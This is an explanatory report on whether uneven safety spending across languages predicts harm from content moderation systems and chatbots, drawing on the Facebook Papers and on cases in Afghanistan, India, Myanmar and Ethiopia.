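# Do gaps in company safety spending predict where AI harms appear?

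## The claim and how it can be tested

Content moderation means finding posts and advertisements that break a platform's rules and removing them or limiting their spread. Social media companies such as Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, use software and paid staff to do this. Chatbot companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do related work on the answers their systems give. Spending on both kinds of work differs widely between languages and regions. An investment gap is a difference in spending relative to the number of users or the amount of content in each language or region.

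Critics have connected gaps in safety spending with serious harm for years. Nicholas and Bhatia, in their 2023 commentary *Toward Better Automated Content Moderation in Low-Resource Languages*, link conspiracy theories, violence and genocide to harmful posts that companies left up in languages other than English. A stronger claim is that the gaps predict harm, so that anyone who knew where a company spends little on safety today could name the places where its AI systems will do damage later. This claim covers both the software that ranks and moderates posts or advertisements and the language models that write chatbots' answers.

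### How a platform handles a post

Most moderation starts with a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to score how likely a post is to break a rule. In the process described in Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), one model predicts whether a post is, for instance, hate speech. A separate system then deletes the post, demotes it so that fewer people see it, or sends it to a human reviewer, who decides whether it breaks the rules. According to Meta's *How review teams work*, cases that depend on context, such as bullying between acquaintances, go to reviewers with the right subject knowledge and language. Reviewers used to spend too much time on mild or harmless posts, so Meta now orders the queue to show them the potentially most harmful posts first.

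Software alone is bad at identifying harmful posts. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers on a representative sample of posts from Twitter (now X). No cut-off score gave both few false alarms and few misses. But about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores, so a classifier can select a small enough set of posts for people to review. The amount of harmful content a platform catches in a language therefore depends on how well the software ranks posts in that language and how many moderators can read them.

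Meta's classifiers improve by learning from thousands of human decisions, so a language with few moderators also provides few decisions to learn from.

According to Nicholas and Bhatia, until about 2018 social media companies generally trained a separate classifier for each language and type of harm. Many have since moved to multilingual models that learn mostly from English text and interpret other languages through their connections to English. The Turkish words for "rain" and "umbrella" may never appear together in such a model's training text, but the model can infer the connection if it links each word to its English counterpart. This method works for general meaning but fails on local usage. The Basque word for "dove", *uso*, is often a homophobic insult, and a model that has learned to associate doves with peace may not flag it.

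Errors of this sort are most common in low-resource languages, which have little digital text or labelled data even when many people speak them. Nicholas and Bhatia give Bengali as one example. *Think Outside the Data* (2025) is an interview study with 22 AI experts who work on Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua. It reports that companies missed ethnic hate speech in Swahili and took down Tamil news articles as dangerous speech. The Tamil case is a wrongful removal, meaning that the post broke no rule.

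### How a chatbot is protected

A chatbot's safeguards apply to the model and its use, because there is no stream of users' posts to sort. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several. During safety training, developers adjust the model so that it declines harmful requests and handles sensitive ones with care. Before release, they test it with rule-breaking prompts, ambiguous prompts and long conversations. After release, classifiers monitor conversations in real time and can steer an answer by adding instructions or, in a narrow set of cases, stop it. Staff also look for patterns of misuse and can close accounts.

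Developers have tended to do this safety work in English and rely on it carrying over to other languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies and concluded that it does not carry over reliably. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) looked for the reason inside the models. The study took the average difference between a model's internal state on harmful English prompts and on safe ones, which serves as a marker of refusal. It then measured how much of that difference reappeared with prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. For most combinations of language and model, less than 10% reappeared, though about 27% did for Swahili in Llama.

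That experiment tested small open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and it measured internal signals, not whether the models answered the harmful prompts. Larger commercial models may do better. Oppong and colleagues cite earlier work that found English training improved refusals in other languages, though mostly in languages with more data.

Filters vary by language too. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) examined how often Microsoft's chatbot Copilot applied its election safeguards to questions about voting. For the European Parliament elections, Copilot applied them to 93% of English prompts and 23% of Greek ones. For the US elections, the lowest rate was 20%, in German. German has abundant data and a rich market, so a lack of either cannot be the whole explanation. The study does not establish whether missing data, a technical omission or a decision by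 Microsoft caused the difference.

### What companies pay for

Moderators are the most visible expense and the easiest to count, while labelled training data is less visible. A developer can cheaply collect huge amounts of English text from the web, but web text in low-resource languages is often machine-translated or assigned to the wrong language. Someone has to find, scan or write better material and then hire native speakers to label it. Nicholas and Bhatia call this a free-rider problem because every company would gain from such data, but no single company would gain enough to pay for it. Safety training has a similar cost, since current methods generally need good example answers in each target language. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) proposes a way to transfer a model's English safeguards using only questions in the other languages, without example answers.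 If methods like this work in commercial products, a small budget will be a weaker sign of poor protection than it is now.

Safety spending also includes the cost of building, running and updating classifiers. Companies must also pay for evaluation, which tests whether the other safety measures work in a given language. Platforms that sell advertising can pay for identity checks on advertisers, which make it harder for fraudsters to buy ads under false names.

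A gap in evaluation can hide all the other gaps. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 covers harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The model gave harmless responses to 94.67% of these requests when tested through the developers' interface without further instructions. That figure combines all seven languages. If each language had the same number of prompts, 99% in six languages and about 69% in the seventh would produce nearly the same average. The figure also doesn't cover any other languages.

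The same tests measure only part of the protection. With the instructions that Anthropic adds on its consumer website, the harmless share rose to 99.53%, cutting failures from about 5.3% to 0.5%. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI likewise runs its safety tests on challenging prompts without the model's surrounding safeguards. A poor score on such a test shows that one layer is weak, but doesn't measure how often users receive dangerous answers.

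No single number measures all these forms of spending. A company may employ many moderators for a language but have no classifier for it, or the reverse. Public evidence usually covers only one form, such as the budget shares in leaked Facebook documents or the moderator counts that platforms publish under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on large platforms.

### Harmful posts, bad answers and injuries

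Discussions of AI harm often conflate three outcomes: harmful content that stays up, faulty or dangerous answers from a model (such as a wrong dose of a medicine), and injuries in the world, where someone loses money, falls ill or is attacked. A hateful post injures nobody if nobody reads it, and a researcher who extracts a dangerous answer in a test has shown only that an injury could happen. Evidence that a spending gap predicts harmful posts or answers therefore doesn't by itself show that it predicts injuries.

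A simple formula connects them:

expected harm = exposure × hazard × (1 − protection)

Exposure is how many people would encounter the harmful content or faulty answer, and how often, without safeguards. Hazard is how much damage an average encounter does, given how dangerous the setting already is, for example because of armed conflict or organised fraud. Protection is the share of those encounters that safeguards prevent, from 0 to 1. Demoting a post counts as protection because it prevents encounters, even though the post stays up.

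Spending on safeguards affects only the last factor. Suppose that two countries each face a million potential encounters with incitement to violence. Protection is 0.9 in the first country and 0.5 in the second, where the company spends less, so 100,000 encounters get through in the first and 500,000 in the second. If hazard is equal, the second country suffers five times as much harm. But if the first country is at war and each encounter there is ten times as dangerous, it suffers twice as much harm as the second despite its better protection, and a forecast based on spending alone would be wrong about which country suffers more.

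The formula also implies that the same increase in protection removes a larger share of the remaining harm when protection is already high. Raising protection from 0.90 to 0.95 halves the remaining harm, while raising it from 0.05 to 0.10 removes only about 5% of it. The same sum of money also buys more protection where the classifier is good and the volume of posts is small.

The formula simplifies by treating its factors as independent, when a war can both multiply hateful posts and make each one more dangerous. It also leaves out wrongful removals, so a company can raise its measured protection by deleting aggressively. Meta warns that technology set too aggressively would remove millions of posts that break no rule.

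### How a match between gap and harm can mislead

Choosing cases after the harm can easily make the prediction look better than it is. Suppose a hundred languages have hardly any moderation, and five of them later see violence organised on social media. An investigator who starts from the violence will find neglect in all five cases, so the pattern will look perfect. The investigator will miss the other 95 languages, which had the same neglect but no such violence, because nobody wrote about them. Testing the prediction requires examining all hundred languages, as well as well-funded languages where violence broke out anyway.

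Detection bias is harder to notice. It arises when the staff and tools whose funding is in question also do the counting. Take two languages with 1,000 harmful posts each, one with strong detection and one with weak:

| | Well-funded language | Neglected language |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share detected | 50% | 5% |
| Company's count | 500 | 50 |
| Harmful posts left up | 500 | 950 |

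Both languages began with the same number of harmful posts, and the neglected language now has almost twice as many still online as the well-funded one. Yet the company's counts make harm look ten times as common in the well-funded language. A researcher who relied on those counts would conclude that more spending goes with more harm, or that neglect does no damage.

Real counts behave this way. After Meta stopped searching proactively for violations of its less serious rules, Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reported that action against hateful content on Facebook fell to 3.4 million items, the lowest figure since 2018. Because Meta was searching less, the drop is not evidence that hateful content declined. Counts can also jump for reasons unrelated to how well users are protected. In an example from Meta's *Content actioned*, spammers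 share the same malicious link in 10 million posts. Once Meta detects the link, it records 10 million removals, mainly because the spam was crude.

The proactive rate, another common statistic, has the same weakness. It is the share of removed posts that the company found before any user reported them. Facebook (2021) gave a rate of more than 97% for hate speech, up from 23.6% when it began reporting, and acknowledged that the rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". Both languages in the table could have a rate of 97%, because the rate is calculated only from posts that were found.

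Prevalence, the share of all content that is harmful, is a better measure because it is estimated from a random sample, which includes material that the classifiers missed. Facebook (2019) samples views instead of posts, so a post's chance of being sampled is proportional to its views. But the company still labels the sample, and reviewers who know a language poorly would mark some harmful posts in that language as harmless.

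Low safety spending and harm can also appear together because they share a cause. Nicholas and Bhatia argue that companies have little commercial reason to invest in languages spoken mainly in poorer countries, even those with hundreds of millions of speakers. Poverty may also mean weaker courts, police and hospitals, which make injury more likely whatever a platform does. Conflict can have a similar effect if it drives away advertisers and potential staff. The investment gap may then still predict harm because it tracks poverty or war, but closing it might do little to reduce that harm.

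Companies also spend more where they already expect trouble, which biases the comparison in the opposite direction. Facebook hired Burmese-speaking staff after violence in Myanmar had drawn international condemnation. A comparison made after the hiring would associate higher spending with severe harm, even if every new moderator did some good. Similarly, the hospital patients who receive the most treatment are often the most likely to die.

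### What a real prediction needs

A spending gap can predict harm only if it is known before the harm occurs. A budget that leaks after a massacre can help explain why it happened, but nobody could have used that budget to forecast it. Much of the relevant information never becomes public in a usable form. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) found that many platforms do not report the accuracy of their classifiers by language, although EU reporting rules require it. X gave figures for only seven languages. YouTube reported that its automated systems caught almost none of the violating user posts and nearly all of the violating advertisements, a difference so large that it raises doubts about what the figures measure.

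Testing the claim requires a measure of harm that doesn't depend on the company. Tonneau and colleagues show how to get one for the first of the three outcomes, content left up. They started from all 375 million public tweets posted on one day in September 2022, drew samples in eight languages and four countries, and had trained native speakers label 540,000 tweets. Five months later they checked which of these were still online. Neither Twitter's classifiers nor its moderators affected what counted as hateful. The design is still limited for forecasting, because eight languages provide only eight points of comparison, regardless of how many tweets were labeled in each, and because it doesn't measure whether the tweets left up injured anyone.

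Finally, the forecast has to beat a simple rule that doesn't require knowing a company's budget, such as "harm follows conflict" or "harm follows user numbers." Suppose that three of the five countries with the largest investment gaps go on to suffer serious harm, but so do four of the five countries with the worst armed conflicts. The gap would then be useful only if adding it to the conflict list improved the forecast, for instance by separating the countries at war where online incitement spread from those where it did not.

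The prediction has failed in some recorded cases, and a fair test counts these along with the successes. Even the link between resources and detection quality, which should be the most reliable part of the claim, holds only partly. Tonneau and colleagues found that classifiers performed particularly badly in non-European languages, as the claim would suggest. But classifiers also performed worse in English, which generally has the most resources, than in several other European languages.

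## Facebook's leaked budget and its missing classifiers

Most of what outsiders know about how Facebook divided its safety spending between countries comes from one leak. Frances Haugen photographed internal documents on her phone while she was a product manager at the company, and in the summer of 2021 she gave them to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The collection contains about 20,000 screenshots, according to New America's *Meta's Missteps* (2023). Her lawyers gave Congress redacted copies, and that October a group of news organisations published stories based on them as the Facebook Papers. Facebook Inc. renamed itself Meta the same month.

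The papers include research reports, slide decks and discussions on the staff message board, so a number in them may be a careful measurement or one employee's rough guess. In *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues count more than 1,300 documents. They have published only some of these, in batches and with private details removed, and wrote that others needed closer review first. According to GIJN's *Introducing FBarchive*, anyone who registers has also been able to search a copy held at Harvard since October 2023. How the documents were selected is a bigger problem than access to them. In *Meta in Myanmar, Part III*, Kissane points out that Haugen's disclosures necessarily contradict the company's public statements, because otherwise she would have had no reason to disclose them, and that the published extracts leave out context and probably dissenting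 views. Facebook similarly complained that the documents were selected and mischaracterised.

The papers are therefore better evidence of what particular employees knew on a particular date than of how much the company spent in total. The dates are valuable for testing a forecast.

### The budget split

The best-known figure concerns misinformation. According to TIME's *The 5 Most Important Revelations From the ‘Facebook Papers’*, 87% of Facebook's global budget for time spent on classifying misinformation went to the United States and 13% to the rest of the world, although North Americans made up only 10% of daily users. Dividing each share of the budget by the share of users gives a rough measure of spending per user:

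| | Share of budget | Share of daily users | Budget share ÷ user share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 87% | 10% | 8.7 |
| Rest of the world | 13% | 90% | 0.14 |

By this measure, Facebook spent about 60 times as much per user in the United States as elsewhere. The budget figure is for the United States but the user figure is for all of North America, and correcting this mismatch would widen the gap. If the United States alone had 8% of daily users, for example, the ratio would be about 77.

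A Washington Post investigation, which appears in News India Times' *How Facebook neglected the rest of the world*, gives a different split. In a 2020 summary of its budget against misinformation, Facebook assigned 84% of "global remit/language coverage" to the United States and 16% to a "Rest of World" group that included India, France and Italy. With these figures, the same calculation gives a ratio of about 47. Neither news report explains why the splits differ, but they may come from different documents or from different ways of counting the same work. Both splits imply a very large gap per user.

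Both splits cover only work on misinformation. They omit the cost of removing hate speech, for instance, and don't show how much of the American share also helped other countries, as an English-language classifier might. Facebook told Iyengar that it had invested $13 billion in safety since 2016 and that most of its third-party fact-checkers were based outside the United States (*Facebook has language blind spots around the world*). The company also said that more than 40,000 people worked on safety (The Daily Beast, *These Are the Most Damning Bits From ‘The Facebook Papers’*). Neither total is broken down by country, so neither contradicts the split.

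The 16% for the rest of the world also covers France and Italy as well as much poorer countries, some of which may have received far less than the average.

### Tiers and at-risk countries

Facebook also ranked countries by how much protection they would get around elections. Platformer's *The tier list* describes the ranking that the company's leaders presented to staff at the end of 2019:

| Tier | Countries | Protection around elections |
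|---|---|---|
| 0 | Brazil, India, United States | "War rooms" for continuous monitoring, dashboards of network activity, alerts to local election officials |
| 1 | Germany, Indonesia, Iran, Israel, Italy | Similar, but with fewer resources for enforcement and for alerts outside the election period |
| 2 | 22 others | No war rooms |
| 3 | All remaining countries | Review of election material only if moderators escalated it |

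In the same year, Facebook began a separate programme for "at-risk countries", where it thought its platform might help incite violence. Two former employees told Reuters, in a report carried by TechCentral, that the company chose these countries based on unrest, ethnic violence, existing laws and the number of users. The programme was meant to give each country translated rules, classifiers in its languages, and staff who could respond to viral hoaxes and incitement at any hour.

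Many countries on the list did not get all of this. The top tier for 2021 contained ten countries, including Pakistan, Ethiopia and Myanmar. In December 2020, Facebook still lacked staff with the right language and local expertise for four of the ten, according to WIRED's *Facebook Is Everywhere; Its Moderation Is Nowhere Close*. Platformer found that Facebook had placed no such experts in any second-tier country.

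Hate speech classifiers took even longer. Employees wrote that building them and improving enforcement typically took a year after a country became a priority. In 2019, staff estimated that training one properly required 4,000 human reviews a day, or almost 1.5 million a year. They recommended classifiers for countries with continuing violence and quicker, temporary tools for brief crises. A country that became a priority only when fighting began could therefore spend the first year of a conflict without a classifier.

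Facebook told Reuters that it decided where to deploy AI based on the size of the market and an assessment of each country's risks. Miranda Sissons, its director of human rights policy, defended its ranking of countries by saying it applied United Nations principles, under which a company should weigh how severe and widespread a problem is and whether it can provide an effective remedy. This is a reasonable way to distribute a limited budget, but it makes it harder to predict harms from gaps in spending, because it directs extra protection to places where Facebook already expected trouble.

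### Afghanistan

Afghanistan shows how a lack of basic tools can weaken moderation at several points. In a December 2020 memo that WIRED obtained, employees warned that Afghans could not easily report hate speech because Facebook had not translated its rules into Pashto or Dari, the country's official languages. According to a research note from 13 January 2021 that Iyengar describes, only a few categories of abuse on the reporting form appeared in Pashto, most sub-categories of hate speech were still in English, and the Pashto term for "hate speech" seemed to be wrong. The Dari instructions had similar problems.

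Facebook also had no list of the slurs and code words common in Afghanistan. Without one, it could not build the automated filters that catch the worst posts, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Facebook’s language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021). In October 2021 the company told Reuters that it had a hate speech classifier for Urdu but still none for Pashto.

These failures reinforce each other. User reports show moderators what to review, and classifiers learn from the moderators' decisions. Facebook's *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020) acknowledges that people in places with low digital literacy may not know that they can report a post. Afghans who did know had to understand a form that was mostly in English. A broken form also makes the company's proactive rate look better. If nobody can report hate speech, software or staff will have found nearly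 all of what Facebook removes, even if it removes very little.

The researchers who studied Afghanistan put the "action rate" for hate speech at 0.23%, in a passage that Kissane quotes. She reads this as the share of hate speech that Facebook removed, which would be about one post in 435. The term could also cover other measures, such as demotion, so the exact share removed is uncertain. The figure is still consistent with the other evidence that Facebook had few ways to find hate speech in Pashto and Dari and acted on very little of it.

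Later research from outside the company can't show how much hateful material Afghans saw. Digital Rights Foundation (2022) spent three months monitoring 29 pages that posted in Pashto and Dari, and used 35 keywords to look for viral posts. This method can find examples and show what kinds of hate speech circulated, but it can't measure prevalence because the researchers chose the pages instead of sampling posts at random.

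The Afghan case therefore supports a link between missing tools and content left up. The evidence for a link to injuries is much weaker. The Taliban seized power in August 2021, months after the employees' warnings, but nobody has shown that better moderation would have changed the course of the war. An outside forecaster also could not have used the warnings, because they became public only in October.

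### India and Assam

India was Facebook's largest market and belonged to tier 0. According to Quartz, the company also saw it as one of the countries most at risk. Going by this high ranking alone, Indian users should have been among the best protected in the world.

In February 2019 a Facebook researcher opened a test account as a new user in India and for three weeks followed every recommendation from the company's algorithms. The New York Times' *In India, Facebook Struggles to Combat Misinformation and Hate Speech* reports that hate speech, misinformation and celebrations of violence filled the feed. Violence had just flared in Kashmir, which probably made the results worse than in a quieter month. The test shows that Facebook's recommendations could lead a new user to such material without any search for it, though one account cannot show what most Indians saw. Such recommendations increase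 exposure, which moderators then have to counteract. Facebook said the test had led it to analyse its recommendation systems more rigorously.

Facebook's public and internal accounts of its classifiers conflict. The company says it introduced hate speech classifiers for Hindi in 2018 and Bengali in 2020, and added classifiers for violence and incitement in both languages in 2021. Yet in an internal presentation on anti-Muslim posts, employees wrote that the "lack of Hindi and Bengali classifiers" meant much of this content was never flagged. The presentation is undated, but a person familiar with the leak told Reuters it was from 2021. The employees may have meant the classifiers for incitement, or they may have thought the existing hate speech classifiers were too weak to count. Either way, the year a classifier launches is a poor guide to how well it protects people.

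Facebook's moderation in India also faced political obstacles. According to the presentation, a single RSS user had generated more than 30 million views. The RSS, or Rashtriya Swayamsevak Sangh, is a Hindu nationalist organisation with ties to the governing party. Citing "political sensitivities", employees had not proposed the group for designation, a step that could have led to penalties. Associated Press (2021) reported that Facebook had been selective in curbing anti-Muslim content in India and that its employees doubted its motives. A Hindi classifier would have found more of these posts, but the company would still have had to decide whether to act against a powerful group.

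The Delhi riots of early 2020 are the clearest case of harm that followed a warning. In meetings in 2018 and 2019, members of the Next Billion Network, a coalition of civil society groups, warned Facebook officials that unchecked hate speech could set off large-scale communal violence in India, according to three people with knowledge of the meetings who spoke to the Washington Post. According to South Asian Voices, Facebook's own researchers recorded a 300% rise in hate speech before the riots, which killed 53 people, most of them Muslims. The coalition said calls to violence stayed up after users flagged them, while Facebook said it removed content that praised or supported the violence.

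This forecast succeeded, but the people who made it relied on knowledge of Indian politics, and there is no sign that they knew Facebook's budget. Facebook says it had a Hindi classifier for hate speech at the time of the riots but none for incitement. The published evidence doesn't show whether the rise in hate speech helped cause the violence or whether both grew out of the same political conflict.

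Assam, a state in north-eastern India, is closer to a proper test because the warnings came more than a year before the violence that employees feared. On 8 February 2020, outside researchers presented Facebook with findings about inflammatory content there, much of it aimed at Bengali-speaking Muslims. Facebook staff saw a high risk of communal violence around the 2021 state election and recommended temporarily demoting inflammatory posts more strongly. They also noted several times that the company had no hate speech classifier for Assamese. The Wire, which reviewed the documents, found that work on demoting key hate words began only in 2020 and that Facebook otherwise relied on human reviewers and fact-checkers.

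The researchers had supplied two slurs and two pages as a starting point, but a longer list would not have solved the problem by itself. Facebook's researchers observed that *Miya*, a word for Bengali-origin Muslims, had become an insult, but that members of the community also used it with pride, for instance in poetry. A filter based only on the word would have removed or hidden both uses.

Meta told The Wire that it had followed the election closely, stopped videos with inflammatory content from playing automatically, and reduced the spread of probable violations while its teams investigated. Emergency measures like these could still give some protection to a language without a classifier. Nobody has published a measure of hate speech in Assamese before and after the election, or compared violence in Assam with violence in similar states, so the forecast, though recorded in time, can't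 be checked against a measured outcome.

### How much hate speech Facebook removed

Facebook's internal estimates of how much harmful content it acted on provide a benchmark for its failures in particular countries. One of Haugen's complaints to the SEC cites an internal estimate that Facebook acted on as little as 3% to 5% of hate speech and about 0.6% of content that broke its rules on violence and incitement. CBS News' *Whistleblower* dates the study to 2021. A data scientist who left the company in December 2020 had already estimated that it removed less than 5% of hate speech, and called that figure optimistic because earlier, more rigorous estimates were closer to 3%.

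These numbers may not all measure the same thing. PhoneArena, summarising the Wall Street Journal, describes the 3% to 5% as a share of the views that hate speech received, while the data scientist wrote about a share of posts. The two can differ widely. For example, a company that deletes 4 of 100 hateful posts would prevent half of the views if those 4 would have attracted half of them. Just Security's *SEC Complaints* notes that the internal estimates are hard to compare with Facebook's public claims because the two use different measures, and the underlying documents were not yet public when it reviewed the complaints.

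The 5% estimate is compatible with Facebook's published proactive rate of about 97%, because that rate leaves out the posts the company missed. Facebook could also raise the rate without improving its software, by making it harder for users to report posts. If software finds 95 hateful posts and users' reports lead to another 20 removals, the proactive rate is 83%. If new hurdles cut those 20 removals to 5, the rate rises to 95% while more hate speech stays up. In May 2019, the company announced new hurdles for users reporting hate speech and said it would close some reports without resolving them. According to the internal note, 75% of such reports concerned posts that broke no rule, so reviewers could do more good by searching for serious violations. The company was also exceeding its budget for outside moderators, according to the same note.

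Facebook replied that removals were the wrong measure. It preferred prevalence, the share of content views that are views of hate speech, which it said had fallen by almost half in three quarters to about 0.05%. It said it demotes posts when it is not confident enough to delete them, and that a lower threshold for automatic deletion would harm people who describe or condemn the hate speech they have experienced.

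The reply is reasonable for the platform as a whole, because demotion protects users and a removal rate ignores it, but it doesn't answer the criticism about particular countries. Suppose a country accounts for 0.1% of Facebook's views and hate speech makes up 1% of what its users see, 20 times the global figure of 0.05%. That country would contribute only 0.001 percentage points to the global figure, which would barely change if hate speech there doubled or disappeared. According to WIRED, Facebook did not publish prevalence for individual countries or languages.

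### Where the prediction holds and where it fails

A country's language coverage is a better guide than its tier to which harmful posts will stay up. India was in tier 0 with the United States, so a forecaster who used the tiers as a measure of protection would have missed the weak coverage of Hindi, Bengali and Assamese. A high tier brought war rooms and election monitoring, which a company can set up in weeks. Classifiers depended on labelled examples and could take a year for each language, and India has 22 officially recognised languages.

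Even so, the removal estimates limit how much language coverage can explain. Taken at face value, they mean that Facebook left up 9,500 to 9,700 of every 10,000 hateful posts across the whole platform, and 9,977 of every 10,000 in Afghanistan. Its removal rate in Afghanistan was 13 to 22 times lower than the overall rate, yet the share of posts left up was only 3% to 5% higher. When a company removes so little anywhere, the number of hateful posts and the danger of the setting matter far more than differences in removal rates. Demotion could change this result if it worked much better in some languages than in others, but no one can check that from the published figures.

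The United States is evidence against the prediction. Facebook spent the most there, yet its employees still struggled with a flood of misinformation before a crowd attacked the Capitol on 6 January 2021. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A whistleblower's power* reports that the company had rolled back many of its emergency measures after the November election and tried to restore them too late. The country's share of the annual budget did not reflect that decision, which lowered protection at a dangerous moment.

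A fair test would also include neglected languages in which nothing serious happened. Facebook said in 2021 that it had 15,000 reviewers covering more than 70 languages and AI systems that detected hate speech in more than 50. A language counts towards the reviewers' total however few reviewers it has, and Haugen told British lawmakers that most supported languages got a tiny fraction of the protection that English did. Users posted in more than 160 languages, so as many as 110 may have had no hate speech classifier. Journalists examined only a few of these, mostly in countries already known for violence. Facebook declined to tell Reuters how many countries lacked a working hate speech classifier, so outsiders cannot count the places where it spent little and no violence followed.

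## Violence in Myanmar and Ethiopia

Critics cite Myanmar and Ethiopia more often than any other countries as proof that weak moderation comes before mass violence. In 2017, Myanmar's army drove most of the Rohingya, a mainly Muslim minority, out of Rakhine State in the west of the country. From November 2020 to November 2022, Ethiopia's government and its allies fought the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), the party that ran the northern region of Tigray. The scale of the harm in both countries is beyond doubt, unlike in Assam, where nobody measured what followed the warnings. The dispute is over how much of the harm Facebook's weak moderation explains.

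### Myanmar before the killings

After Myanmar opened its phone market in 2013, the price of a SIM card fell from more than $200 to as little as $2, and phone companies let customers use Facebook without paying for data. Facebook was the only website many people used. Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018) documented that very few people at the company could read what these users wrote. The timeline below combines that investigation with the 2018 findings of a UN Human Rights Council fact-finding mission and with *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), which Facebook commissioned from BSR, a non-profit consultancy.

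| Year | Users | Burmese-speaking reviewers | Warnings to Facebook | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1.1% of the population online | Not known | First complaints from civil society groups | Attacks in Rakhine State: at least 192 dead, more than 140,000 displaced |
| 2013 | Not known | Not known | A filmmaker meets a senior executive | Further violence in Rakhine State |
| 2014 | Not known | 1 | Activists send examples; the government complains | Riots in Mandalay: 2 dead |
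| 2015 | 7.3 million | 2, later about 4 | Two talks at Facebook's headquarters | |
| 2016 | Not known | Not known | Contacts continue | Army operations from October: 87,000 flee |
| 2017 | Not known | Not known | Contacts continue | Army operations from August: up to 10,000 dead on a conservative estimate, nearly 725,000 flee by mid-2018 |
| 2018 | 18 to 20 million | About 60 in June, 99 in November | Myanmar groups write to Mark Zuckerberg | |

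In 2015 Facebook had about 1.8 million users in Myanmar for each reviewer who could read Burmese. Reuters gives no count for August 2017, the month that matters most.

A report of hate speech could fail at several points. At first the reporting form was in English, which most people in Myanmar don't speak. Reports then went to reviewers in Manila, none of whom knew Burmese until 2015, or to a single contractor in Dublin. One former Manila reviewer told Reuters that the team would say it didn't know the language and leave Facebook to solve the problem. Former reviewers said they sometimes had only a few seconds per post and had learned to give users the benefit of the doubt. Activists complained for six weeks about a post that showed a photo of an aid worker and called him a traitor. Facebook rejected the first report because the user had flagged the photo, not the words above it.

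Software could not make up for the missing reviewers. Most people in Myanmar typed in Zawgyi, a way of encoding Burmese letters that doesn't match the international standard, and Facebook acknowledged that this made automatic detection harder. When Reuters ran a post that called for killing every Muslim in the country through Facebook's translation tool, it produced "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar." Facebook replied that it used a different system to detect hate speech.

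In 2014 Facebook worked with a coalition of Burmese groups on digital stickers that users could attach to hateful posts, with messages such as "think before you share". The stickers may have made things worse. According to coalition members cited by Kissane, the ranking software counted them as engagement and showed the posts to more people.

In May 2015, David Madden, who ran a technology hub in Yangon, told about a dozen Facebook staff that people were using the platform to stir up hatred. Chris Tun, a consultant who contacted the company for the government after the Mandalay riots, had to translate posts into English for it. Facebook employees also mentioned the single Burmese reviewer in a private chat group, apparently the one they shared with Myanmar activists. Some outsiders therefore knew of both the gap and the danger two or three years before the army's campaign. This makes Myanmar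 a better test of prediction than Afghanistan, where the internal warnings became public only afterwards.

### What Facebook added in Myanmar

In April 2018, Zuckerberg told US senators that Facebook was hiring dozens more Burmese speakers, and the company set a target of 100 by the end of the year. *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* (Warofka, 2018), the company's response to BSR, reported that it had hired 99 by November. That left about 200,000 users per reviewer, roughly a ninth of the 2015 figure. *How Facebook's language gaps muzzle political speech* (2021), an Associated Press report carried by Dawn, later said that Facebook had never disclosed how many it ultimately hired or which of the country's many dialects they covered. Facebook had published the figure of 99, but a total for one month doesn't show whether the team lasted or could read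 minority languages.

Facebook also reported that its software was finding more hate speech. In the third quarter of 2018, it acted on about 64,000 items in Myanmar and had found 63% of them before any user reported them, up from 13% at the end of 2017. This proactive rate leaves out everything the company missed. In August 2018, when the team had about 60 members, Reuters and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found that more than 1,000 posts, comments and images attacking Rohingya or other Muslims were still online, some of them six years old.

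The new reviewers probably contributed little to the largest single reduction in exposure. Within hours of the UN mission's first report that August, Facebook removed 18 accounts and 52 pages that almost 12 million people followed, according to The Jakarta Post (2018). BSR describes those removed as 20 military individuals and organisations. Facebook needed some knowledge of Myanmar to identify them, but mainly it had to be willing to ban a country's army, including its commander-in-chief.

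More protection on Facebook did not bring peace to Myanmar, where the army seized power in February 2021 and a civil war followed. The campaign group Global Witness said that Facebook was still recommending army propaganda after the coup.

Hate speech also remained easy to find. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) found 232 hateful Facebook posts between August 2025 and July 2026, more than half of them aimed at the Rohingya. After a month, 132 had disappeared. The researchers reported the other 100 to Facebook, which deleted three, and then 13 more on appeal. The remaining 84 posts, 36% of the original 232, stayed up.

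This result is not comparable with the leaked estimates that Facebook removed 3% to 5% of hate speech. The researchers did not draw a random sample, and they left out the most dangerous posts because they reported those immediately. They also couldn't tell whether Facebook or the author had deleted a post. Even so, a user who reported a post that had been up for at least a month had little chance of getting it removed.

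### Ethiopia

There is no year-by-year count of reviewers for Ethiopia like the one for Myanmar, so the evidence of a gap comes mainly from the Facebook Papers. In 2020 an employee warned on Facebook's internal message board of significant gaps in countries at risk of violence, especially Myanmar and Ethiopia. Reuters reported from the papers that Facebook lacked classifiers for hate speech in Amharic and Oromo, Ethiopia's two most widely spoken languages. The National Endowment for Democracy's *Digital Directions* (2021), a summary of the press coverage, also lists Ethiopia among the at-risk countries where Facebook had not deployed such tools.

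| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About a year before the war | The UN expert on freedom of expression urges social media companies to set up rapid channels for reports from Ethiopian civil society |
| 2020 | Facebook has no hate speech classifier for Amharic or Oromo |
| November 2020 | War begins in Tigray |
| December 2020 | Facebook has Ethiopia in its top tier of at-risk countries for 2021 |
| October 2021 | Facebook says it can now detect hate speech automatically in both languages |
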